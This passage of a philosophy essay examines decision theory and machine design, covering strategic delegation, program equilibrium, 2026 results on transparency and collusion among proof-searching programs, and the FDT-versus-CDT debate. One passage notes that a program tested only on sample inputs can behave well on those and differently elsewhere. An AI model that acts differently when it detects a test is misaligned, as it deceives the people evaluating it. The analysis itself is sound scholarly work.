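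For example, suppose each firm sells 106 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's price, and the unit cost is again $40. Two profit-maximizers will each charge $62 and earn $968. If the owners can choose their managers' contracts, both will hire managers who treat the cost as $43. These managers will each charge $64 and earn their owners $1,008. An owner who set her own price against a rival charging $64 would choose $62.50, so the free-choice requirement forbids these managers too. In this market, the requirement would reduce each firm's profit by $40, and buyers would gain from the lower price.

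An owner has no reason to distort her manager's aims if there is nobody to influence. A monopolist wants her manager to maximize profit, and Fershtman and Judd show that the best contract also approaches profit maximization as the number of competing firms grows.

The gain from an aggressive manager also depends on how flexible the other firm's manager is. Suppose demand were certain and an owner could order her manager to make exactly 20 units. The other owner would then gain nothing from an aggressive manager, because her manager would not cut production in response. It would again be an equilibrium for both firms to make 20. But Fershtman and Judd point out that an owner who doesn't know what demand will be wants a manager who can respond to it. A manager who adapts to the market will also adapt to an aggressive competitor. The same would be true of a machine, so a rival designer has the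 most to gain against decision-makers that respond intelligently to what they face.

### Programs that read each other

In strategic delegation, a visible design changes what a rival does. It can also let two designers cooperate where free players would not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a peaceful example of such a situation. Rose and Bill each own a cap, but each prefers the colour of the other's. Each can either give the other their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Suppose that, for each of them, a swap is worth 2, keeping only their own cap 0, having both caps 3, and having neither −1. As in the twins' prisoner's dilemma, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.

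Repeating the game need not help. Howard (1988) notes that if the players know how many rounds there will be, both defect in every round under every Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only her own. Howard then describes a program that can recognize a copy of itself.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, turned this idea into a general theory. Instead of choosing acts, the players submit programs. A computer runs the programs, and each of them can read the other's text. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann, who explained that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. For the prisoner's dilemma, he proposed the following program:

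*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If Rose and Bill both submit it, the two texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects, and he gets at most 0. Rose is in the same position, so neither gains by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz calls such a set of programs a program equilibrium. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) points out that players can make credible commitments when they can read each other's code, but not in the ordinary game.

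Now suppose Rose can step in at the last moment and choose the act herself. Bill's program has already read hers and will give her his cap. She can get 2 by giving her cap in return or 3 by keeping it. A causal theorist would keep it, and so would an evidential theorist who already knew what Bill's program would do. A program that made this calculation for her would do no better, because its text would be different and Bill's program would defect.

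The free-choice requirement bars a causal theorist from submitting Tennenholtz's program solely because the program cooperates with a copy of itself. She may submit only programs that always defect. If both players are causal theorists who accept the requirement, they each get 0 instead of 2.

Letting programs read each other doesn't guarantee a good result, though. If Bill submits a program that always defects, Rose can't do better than defect as well, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. In any game, each player has a threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold her. Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing acts, or by randomizing among them independently, as long as every player gets at least her threat point. The programs act to produce these payoffs if all their texts match. If one player's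 text differs, the others' programs hold her to her threat point.

In the cap game, the threat point is 0 for both players. In one possible bargain, Rose always gives her cap and Bill gives his half the time. Rose then averages 0.5 and Bill 2.5, but neither can gain by submitting another program. Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always stop. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* proves a more general result for ordinary programs, with payoffs that shrink as the programs use more computing time.

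### Cooperating with programs that are not copies

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If Bill adds a comment to his copy or renames a variable, his program will still follow the same rule, but the two texts will differ and both programs will defect. Two designers who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce the same text even if they want the same bargain. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* offers an early fix, a program that recognizes similar programs as well as exact copies.

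Another repair is to have the program search for a proof about what its opponent will do. Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs of this kind in 2014, and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analysed versions that search only for proofs up to a certain length. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The opponent's text can be completely different from DUPOC's. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC will never cooperate with a program that defects against it.

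DUPOC cooperates with a copy of itself, although the reasoning looks circular because each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate. If S has a short enough proof, each copy will find that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, so S will be true. The proof system can prove this conditional by examining the programs. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows that a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So a proof of S exists, and both copies find it and cooperate. Critch and colleagues showed that the argument still works when the programs can search only for proofs of limited length, provided the limit is high enough.

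DUPOC cooperates when it proves that its opponent will cooperate. A free causal theorist with the same proof would defect, because defecting would get her 3 instead of 2. The free-choice requirement therefore also excludes DUPOC, even though no opponent can exploit it.

A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. Two programs that only simulated each other would never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the opponent's program would act against it and copies that act. When it plays a copy of itself, each simulation starts another until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Every program in the chain then copies that act, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games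 that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous act.

An opponent that always defects can exploit his program slightly. If ε is 5%, that opponent gets 3 in one game out of twenty and 0 in the others, an average of 0.15. This is far below the 2 it could get by cooperating, so nobody gains by switching to a program that always defects.

The repairs also work together. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that if one player submits the simulating program and the other submits one that looks for proofs, the programs cooperate, and neither player gains by changing programs. The designers therefore don't have to agree on the same program text, or even the same method. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that programs that rely on simulation can't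 achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

### Results from 2026

Critch and colleagues found that the behavior of two such programs can be surprisingly hard to predict. Some pairs that seem likely to defect cooperate, and others do the reverse. The researchers left several match-ups as open problems, including DUPOC against its mirror image CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

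Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved this problem for a particular proof system. In that system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two programs must do opposite things when they meet. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. CUPOD gets the worst payoff because it cooperates by default. The researchers verified this result and the others in their theory with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

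They then examined a set of eight programs, using the same payoffs as in the cap game. Some equilibria had full cooperation, some had none, and in one the players cooperated with each other 11 times out of 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DUPOC at least one time in nine. They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population they tried became fully cooperative. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% of the populations did.

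The researchers chose these small sets of simple programs themselves, so we can infer little from the percentages about how often cooperation would arise elsewhere. Some of the match-ups also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. But the results show that cooperation need not depend on a designer picking a generous program, because programs in these simulations spread only by earning more.

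Duclaux and colleagues also asked what happens if programs have only partial information about each other. Suppose Bill can always replace his program with one that looks the same to Rose's program but does whatever he likes. Her program can't respond to a change it can't detect, so he can switch to defection and lose nothing. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can do this, and neither chooses a program at random, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect.

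For cases in between, they measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. They also gave each program a level of caution. At a caution level of 80%, a program cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate. When the information was about how the programs behave, both players defected in every equilibrium at this caution level with 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Cooperation required only 14% transparency at a caution level of 50%, but 100% transparency at a caution level of 100%.

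The sharp jump partly reflects the researchers' assumption about the unsolved problem. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

### When a visible design pays

All of these gains depend on others observing the design. Suppose the first owner hires the manager who treats the unit cost as $25 but keeps his contract secret. The rival expects an ordinary competitor and makes 20 units. The manager then makes (75 − 20)/2 = 27.5, the price falls to $52.50, and the owner earns $343.75. She would have earned $400 with a manager who maximized profit. So if she can't show the rival her design, she has no reason to violate the free-choice requirement.

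An owner's word is not enough, because she would like the rival to believe she has hired an aggressive manager whether or not she has. Testing may not be enough either. Duclaux and colleagues observe that if one player can only test the other's program on sample inputs, it can behave well on those and differently on all the rest. Testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

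The design must also be hard to revise. After the rival has settled on 15 units, the first owner would like to overrule her manager and cut output from 30 to 22.5, which would raise her profit from $450 to $506.25. If the rival knows that she can do this, it will treat her as an ordinary competitor, and each firm will go back to making 20. Fershtman and Judd therefore assume that managers' contracts last a long time and rarely change. Program equilibrium needs a similar assumption. If Rose could replace her program after Bill's had read it, she would install one that defects, and Bill would have no reason to submit a program that cooperated with hers. So a designer who keeps the power to correct her machine's choices may lose the benefit of having built it.

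Finally, the designer has to fix the design before the others act. If the rival has already made its 20 units, an aggressive manager earns his owner $343.75, the same as when his contract is secret. But this requirement also gives each side a reason to commit first. If both owners order their managers to make 30 units, each hoping the other will give way, the price falls to $40 and neither firm earns anything.

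## Does a good design make the resulting act rational?

A shopkeeper might install a program that starts a price war if a rival opens. She has chosen well if the program keeps the rival out, but if the rival opened anyway, the price war would only lose her money. Philosophers disagree about whether such an act is rational simply because it comes from a good design. If it is, a free reasoner in the program's place could rationally start the price war too, and the free-choice requirement would not exclude the program. If it isn't, the shopkeeper has rationally built something that would act irrationally if the rival opened, and the question is whether that is a reason not to build it.

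### Gauthier and Parfit

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition, even when a different act would benefit the agent more. He considered a disposition rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other.

Gauthier used this claim to defend keeping agreements. He assumed that people can judge each other's dispositions fairly well, though not perfectly. In the cap game, suppose Rose's partners give up their caps only if they think she is disposed to give up hers, and they judge her correctly 80% of the time. If she is disposed to give, she averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4. If she is disposed to keep, she averages 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. So Gauthier would call it rational for Rose to give up her cap, although she would be 1 better off keeping it, whatever her partner does.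 If her partners were right less than two-thirds of the time, the disposition to keep would be better.

Derek Parfit argued against an earlier version of this claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill the man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it is still irrational for him to then invite the robber to hurt the children he loves.

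Parfit has another case, which avoids the objection that a drugged man isn't really choosing. Two people share an island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so the other has to work for him. The worker turns himself into someone who visibly ignores all threats. This is rational, because it takes away the point of threatening him. One day the man with the bomb forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The worker refuses, knowing that they will both die. By Gauthier's standard, his refusal is rational. Parfit thinks that it is plainly irrational, but that it was rational for the worker to become someone who would refuse.

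Gauthier later narrowed his claim. In a 1994 article, he held that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if she had never made the plan. Keeping a promise usually meets this condition, because she has already received something in return, but carrying out a failed threat doesn't. On this view, Rose can rationally hand over her cap if her partner has done the same, but the shopkeeper's program would still act irrationally if it started a price war.

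### Criteria and procedures

Parfit's position relies on the difference between a criterion of rightness, which is a claim about what makes an act rational, and a decision procedure, which is how an agent decides what to do. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates the difference with chess. A player wins by checkmate, but she will play badly if she thinks only about checkmate. She does better with rules of thumb such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, someone could satisfy a utilitarian criterion in everything she does without ever having heard of utilitarianism.

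Later that year, two participants in an online discussion applied this distinction to decision theory. One used "R_CDT" for the claim that a decision is rational only if it has the best expected causal effects, and "P_CDT" for a procedure that always outputs the decisions R_CDT counts as rational. This participant was sympathetic to CDT and knew a few others who were, but didn't know any who wanted to build machines that run P_CDT. Building a machine is itself an act with effects, and building one that runs some other procedure will often have better effects.

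The other participant objected that what makes a decision good is the same in an AI as in a brain. The rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, even though they compute differently. The first participant agreed. If it is irrational for a person to take one box, it is also irrational for a machine with the same aims and information. But even if the same standard applies to people and machines, whether it is rational to build the machine is a different question from whether the machine's act is rational.

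The objector also argued that CDT is self-effacing, meaning that its criterion, R_CDT, recommends following a procedure other than P_CDT. A causal theorist who could change how she makes decisions would replace P_CDT with a rule that still two-boxes when the forecast came before the change. The objector found this rule unnatural and thought it would be simpler to give up R_CDT as well.

The first participant accepted that this is some evidence against R_CDT, but thought the alternative had a worse problem. That alternative, which the participant called R_UDT, counts an act as rational only if the procedure that does best over an agent's lifetime would choose it. R_UDT can require an act that the agent knows will make things worse. The objector replied that a policy of never knowingly making things worse would itself make things worse. That may be true, but it only shows that having the policy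 has bad effects. Similarly, an insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep will stay awake, but it doesn't follow that she would be wrong to want to sleep.

Unlike the insomniac and the bad chess player, however, who fail by their own standards, a causal theorist who follows P_CDT perfectly makes no mistake by hers. She does worse because other people respond to how she is going to choose. A defender of R_UDT can therefore say that this kind of self-effacement is more troubling than the familiar kind. Still, the man with the robber in his house was in a similar position, because the robber could predict how a rational father would respond, and most people would still call him irrational while the drug lasts.

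MacAskill proposes "global" CDT, which applies CDT to everything we might evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. On this view, it can be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance if other people can tell what sort of person you are. Abram Demski, a defender of UDT, replies that we can then also evaluate an algorithm's output on a given input. If "cooperate" is the best output on this input, a global theorist seems to give two verdicts on one event. But these verdicts conflict only if they answer the same question. "Cooperate" can be the best output to have programmed last week, when other people could still respond to it, and still be the worse act to choose today.

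### The argument from success

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to separate rational acts from profitable dispositions. Their main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up with more utility. They point out that anyone would be glad to hear a beloved daughter followed FDT, and they would find it strange if the correct theory of rationality were one parents should hide from their children.

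They give an example in which a blackmailer has information that would harm both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim pays her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose 0.09% of the time she wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse. A victim disposed to pay always loses $1,000. A victim disposed to refuse loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. So under FDT the victim should refuse, even after the program has started and refusing will cost her $1,000,000. She should pay only if the blackmailer's error rate is above 0.1%.

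Because of cases like the predictor who rewards only the alphabetical rule, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. But they admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, if someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent, the outcome depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses.

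Comparing outcomes can also mislead when the cases compared are selected. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will refuse. Among people who get the letter, those who pay lose only $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, because the predictor writes only to payers without termites and refusers with them. The homeowner's disposition has no effect on whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, people disposed to pay lose $100,900 on average and people disposed to refuse lose $100,000.

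An evidential theorist who has received the letter will pay, although she would not have designed a machine that pays. Under both CDT and FDT, she should refuse.

Another of their cases, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss, is harder for CDT. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted perfectly where the man will be and will go there. The man can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values his life at $1,000,000. If he expects to stay, CDT favours fleeing, and if he expects to flee, it favours staying. On one standard version of CDT, he settles on a 50.05% chance of staying, where the two options look equally good. Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine offering him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict, which would give him a real 50% chance of survival. He refuses it because, when he weighs his options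 causally, he already seems to have that chance.

This case is meant to show that CDT is a bad theory of how to act, as well as a bad thing to build into a machine. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that most causal theorists don't accept that CDT goes wrong in such cases. If they are mistaken, they should revise their criterion for acts, and the free-choice requirement would then permit different machines. But whether a designer has to follow that requirement would still be a separate question.

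### What counts as doing better?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents depends on how we measure success. FDT agents are less likely to be blackmailed, so selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But if a CDT agent and an FDT agent have both already received the blackmail letter, the CDT agent does far better. Schwarz prefers to compare the theories across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. He admits he can't prove that this is the right test.

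A designer choosing a machine has reason to count the situations it will avoid as well as the ones it will face. The population average is therefore closer to what she needs, but it doesn't always favour FDT. Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children, while a causal theorist in his place would have none and be happier.

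A commenter objected that if every ancestor reasoned this way with certainty, the story would become inconsistent. Schwarz answered that he had in mind a father who probably, but not certainly, made the same choice. The case also shows that an FDT agent's reasoning differs from a designer's. Someone designing the man's decision procedure today couldn't affect whether his father had children, so she would design him to have none.

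MacAskill similarly objects that whether the beloved daughter's parents should hope she follows FDT depends on what the world is like, just as an engineer's choice of decision rule does for Schwarz. He adds that the best procedure for her is probably a collection of rough rules, since nobody has time to calculate expected utilities at every moment. He also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares shift between several meanings of success, most often the utility an agent gets over her lifetime. In his view, lifetime utility is a way to evaluate decision procedures, whereas causal and evidential theorists are proposing criteria for acts.

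The defender of FDT in the 2019 discussion denied that it is only a proposal about procedures. Researchers who work on FDT care much more about which outputs are right than about the steps that lead to them. If so, FDT does compete with CDT, but using its success to settle the dispute would beg the question. A causal theorist can agree that one-boxers usually leave richer but deny that this shows they acted well. She will also say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on what is already in the box.

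Schwarz also suggests that a designer could build a successful agent by keeping CDT and changing what the agent cares about. In his version of the twins' dilemma, both prisoners serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose one twin cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own. If the other stays silent, their sentences total two years if she stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so a causal theorist with these aims can stay silent. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay.

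Schwarz would build an agent like this for a world like ours, although it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Like the aggressive manager, this agent fails the free-choice requirement unless the designer shares its aims. So even someone who rejects FDT completely can have reason to build agents that the requirement forbids.

### Bomb

MacAskill tests FDT with a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent, then put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the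 universe, so nobody will ever respond to her choice.

Under FDT she should take Left, because if her algorithm output Left, the predictor's simulation of her would almost certainly have done so too, and there would be no bomb. Under CDT and EDT she should pay the $100. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory has to satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the one with the highest utility.

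Suppose someone is designing a machine for this situation before the predictor examines it. Let V be the dollar loss she would consider as bad as the machine's destruction. A machine that takes Right always loses $100. A machine that takes Left even when it sees the bomb loses V once in 10²⁴ cases, so its average loss is V/10²⁴. The machine that takes Left is therefore the better design if V is less than $10²⁶. Nobody values a machine that highly, and people accept much greater risks to their own lives when they drive across town to save $100. But if we judge the act when the bomb is in view, taking Left saves $100 and is certain to destroy the machine.

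This calculation assumes that the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb in Left, but the case doesn't specify this, as a commenter on MacAskill's critique noted. If the simulation sees an empty box, the designer can do better with a machine that takes Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The predictor will expect this machine to take Left, so the machine will almost never see a bomb, and if it does, it will pay $100 and survive. So the designer has to know which input the predictor is testing.

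Demski replies to MacAskill that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to be in it. In Bomb, that account makes the odds 10²⁴ to one that an agent who takes Left will never see the bomb. He compares an agent who takes Left and does see it to a gambler who takes an excellent bet and loses. He argues that the gambler shouldn't call the bet irrational just because he now knows the outcome.

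MacAskill objects to judging acts by earlier probabilities. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. Your earlier probabilities favor avocado, yet obviously you should take hummus. Demski answers that UDT uses earlier probabilities to evaluate whole policies. The policy that looked best beforehand was to take whichever sandwich you turned out to prefer, so under UDT you should take hummus too. This answer works because your policy has no effect on which sandwich you prefer. In Bomb, the agent's policy does affect what she is likely to see, so the best policy can require an act that is terrible given what she sees.

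Demski is right that the comparison with gambling fits a designer. She places a bet when she builds the machine, and if it burns, she can still say the bet was good. The comparison fits the agent in front of the boxes less well, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent can still take Right. If a gambler could withdraw his stake after seeing the dice, nobody would advise him to leave it on the table because the bet had been good.

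Some defenders of FDT try to justify the act of taking Left by saying that the agent might be the simulation. If she is, taking Left saves the real person and she loses little. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) replies in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent knows she isn't it. And if she cares only about herself, she has no reason to save someone else even if she is the simulation. The commenter on MacAskill's critique made a similar point about UDT, which assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking any individual in them as "me". This may not fit people, who often care about themselves in particular, but the commenter saw no reason to build that kind of selfishness into an AI.

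### The exchange of 2026

On 29 June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog published a case against FDT that discussed Bomb and added another example. A predictor puts everyone in the world to sleep. He wakes you only if he predicts, with 99.9% accuracy, that thirty years later you will cut off your own leg for no benefit. Under FDT, you should cut it off when the thirty years are up, because agents who do so are much more likely to wake up. Bentham's Bulldog replies that you are already awake. He says it may be good to have a disposition that makes you cut off your leg, but that doesn't make doing it rational. In his view, decision theories are about rational choices, and how to program an AI is a different subject.

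He also argues that FDT gives no definite advice. An FDT agent has to imagine that her decision function gives a different output, and then ask what else would be different. If a predictor uses a similar but not identical algorithm, there may be no fact about whether its output would change too. MacAskill had already raised a version of this problem with two calculators. One works normally, and the other shows a minus sign exactly when the first would not. They might be running different algorithms, or the same algorithm with a different notation for negative numbers. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves determines which.

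A published decision theorist answered on 3 July with a more practical version of FDT. An agent starts with the act that CDT recommends, then looks for processes elsewhere that match its own decisions once their inputs and outputs are relabelled. The two calculators match by this test, so there is no need to settle whether they "really" run the same algorithm. If the agent finds a probable match, it works out which policy would be best if the match is real, and allows for the chance that it isn't. It departs from CDT only if this policy has a higher expected utility.

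The agent can look for evidence of a match by running two programs on many inputs, or by testing a predictor in randomized trials. If a predictor simulates the agent, the agent will one-box. If the predictor only checks for a gene that correlates with two-boxing, nothing suggests that the gene would change with the agent's decision, so the agent will take both boxes. This proposal makes FDT easier to apply, although it relies on the agent's judgement about which matches are real.

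The reply also compares Bomb to a ransomware attack, in which an extortionist encrypts a company's data and demands $100 to restore it. The attack costs him money if the company refuses to pay, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company with a firm policy of refusing will almost never be attacked. If he attacks it by mistake, it will lose its data, and this loss is a downside of its policy. The author thinks that critics of FDT judge what happens in the one unlucky case while defenders judge the whole policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle who is correct.

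That comparison explains why a company would want the policy, but Bentham's Bulldog can accept all of it, since he agrees that it may be better to be disposed to refuse. To show that refusing is rational once the attack has happened, a defender of FDT needs a reason to judge the act by the policy, and the policy's benefits don't provide one. They do give the company a reason to install software that refuses automatically.

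The dispute about matching algorithms also matters less to a designer. Before she installs a one-boxing machine, she only needs to know how the predictor will respond to it. She can work this out from ordinary causes, such as the predictor's habit of inspecting source code, without deciding what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output. She has to answer that harder question only if she wants to build a machine that works by FDT.

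### Installing a machine is also an act

A causal theorist who follows the free-choice requirement can violate her own criterion. Before the forecast, installing the one-boxing machine has the best expected effects, so it is rational by R_CDT. The requirement forbids her to install it, so if she obeys, she chooses irrationally by the theory that was supposed to justify the requirement. An evidential theorist has the same problem with transparent boxes.

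To defend the requirement, she would have to add that it is wrong to bring about an irrational act even when doing so has the best results. Parfit's robber case makes this hard to believe. Few people think the father should have refused the drug because he would act irrationally under its influence. If the one-boxing machine leaves $1,000 behind, the designer bears the loss, which she already took into account when she chose the machine.

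The requirement seems more attractive to someone who accepts FDT or Gauthier's original claim. She thinks a free reasoner would take one box and refuse to pay the blackmailer, so she may build machines that do the same. But she doesn't need the requirement for this, since she could compare how well the machines do. The requirement can also rule out a design that would benefit her. If a rival firm can read a manager's contract but can't predict how the owner herself would reason, the owner may gain from hiring an aggressive manager. A free reasoner with her aims would produce less in the manager's place, even under FDT, because the rival responds to the contract, not to her reasoning.

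One participant in the 2019 discussion also raised the possibility that no criterion of rationality is correct. If so, the free-choice requirement can't rest on facts about which acts are rational. A designer could still adopt the requirement as a personal rule, but she would need some reason to prefer it to a rule that gets her more of what she wants.

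## Could the designer adopt the better algorithm herself?

If a causal theorist would install a one-boxing program in a machine, she may wonder whether to install one in herself. The self-adoption requirement permits her to build the program only if she would adopt it herself, given the ability. If she can change herself, adopting an algorithm is one of her free choices. But the free-choice requirement applies to each later act separately, so it can forbid her to build into a machine an algorithm that she would freely adopt.

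How often this happens depends on what people can do to themselves, and when.

### A promise in the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit also describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The man offers the only other driver a large reward for a lift home, but he has no money with him and would have to pay on arrival. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him there for the night.

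Parfit argues that the man can't get home just by deciding to keep his promise. His character must change too, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. He can decide to pay only if he believes that he will stop being someone who never acts against his own interests, and the driver will trust him only if this belief is true.

Decision theorists often tell a harsher version, in which the man will die if the driver leaves him. Suppose he values his life at $1,000,000, the reward is $1,000, and the driver reads faces correctly 90% of the time. The man's expected payoff is 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100 if he is disposed to pay, and 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 if he is disposed to keep the money. But once he is safely home, neither CDT nor EDT gives him a reason to pay, because he already knows that he has survived.

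Parfit thinks people can often change their dispositions by forming habits, changing their work or reading certain books. If the man could become trustworthy in one of these ways, it would be irrational for him not to. But Parfit also considers people who can't make themselves disposed to do what they believe is irrational. Such a person would first have to change his beliefs about rationality, and he would have a self-interested reason to do so. A causal theorist lost in the desert could therefore have an excellent causal reason to come to believe FDT. He might not be able to act on that reason, though, since people usually can't believe something just because the belief would benefit them.

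### Intending to drink a toxin

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) argues that intentions are limited in much the same way. In his example, a billionaire shows you a toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if a reliable brain scanner finds that, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. Once the money arrives, you may change your mind and keep it without drinking the toxin.

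You would happily be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't affect that, so you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You can foresee this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you could intend to. Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

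The billionaire's terms don't let you give yourself an extra reason to drink the toxin, such as by signing a contract to give everything you own to a political party you dislike if you don't drink. They also rule out hypnosis and hired killers. Kavka concludes that our reasons for action constrain our intentions, just as our evidence constrains our beliefs. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers who discuss the case agree that an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention just by deciding to.

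Some of those who disagree have a different view of what is rational. Drinking meets the condition Gauthier adopted in 1994, because a day's illness and $1 million would leave you better off than if you had never made the plan. If you accept his condition, you have a reason to drink, so you can intend to drink. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticizes Gauthier's response to the puzzle and a related response by Edward McClennen. But even if Gauthier and McClennen are right, only people who already believe that drinking would be rational can collect the money. It doesn't follow that a causal theorist can join them when the offer arrives.

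A designer has an easier task. Suppose the billionaire made the same offer about a robot and counted a fixed instruction as an intention. The designer could program the robot to drink, and it would pass the test at midnight. If the scanner examined only the robot, she could even plan to delete the instruction once the money arrived. One person can't both intend to drink and plan to cancel that intention, but here the intention would be the robot's and only the plan would be hers.

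### Binding and resolve

A person who can't simply intend an act may still be able to bind herself to it. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) uses a case with no predictor to show how useful this would be. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, and finishes in two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10.

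Taking any single piece doesn't change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many. So whatever she does about the others, taking a given piece makes her slightly better off, and she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first hundred pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

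Arntzenius and colleagues don't treat this as a fault in standard decision theory, because they think rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in this situation. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects that this shows only that Eve would do well in a different situation, where she had more options. Being omniscient would also be good, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad results for people who aren't.

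This objection also applies to the words "if she could" in the self-adoption requirement. A causal theorist may sincerely say that she would become a one-boxer if she could, and still take both boxes because she can't. Endorsing the better algorithm helps her only if she can install it in herself, whereas a designer may be able to install it in a machine.

Meacham distinguishes two things binding could mean. It could mean extra acts that take someone straight to the outcome of a plan, as if Eve could press a button that would accept a hundred pieces and decline the rest. Or it could mean extra willpower, which ensures that she carries out whatever she plans. Willpower can't help someone who always acts as CDT recommends, because she would carry out a plan that agrees with CDT anyway, and she can't carry out any other plan while still always following CDT.

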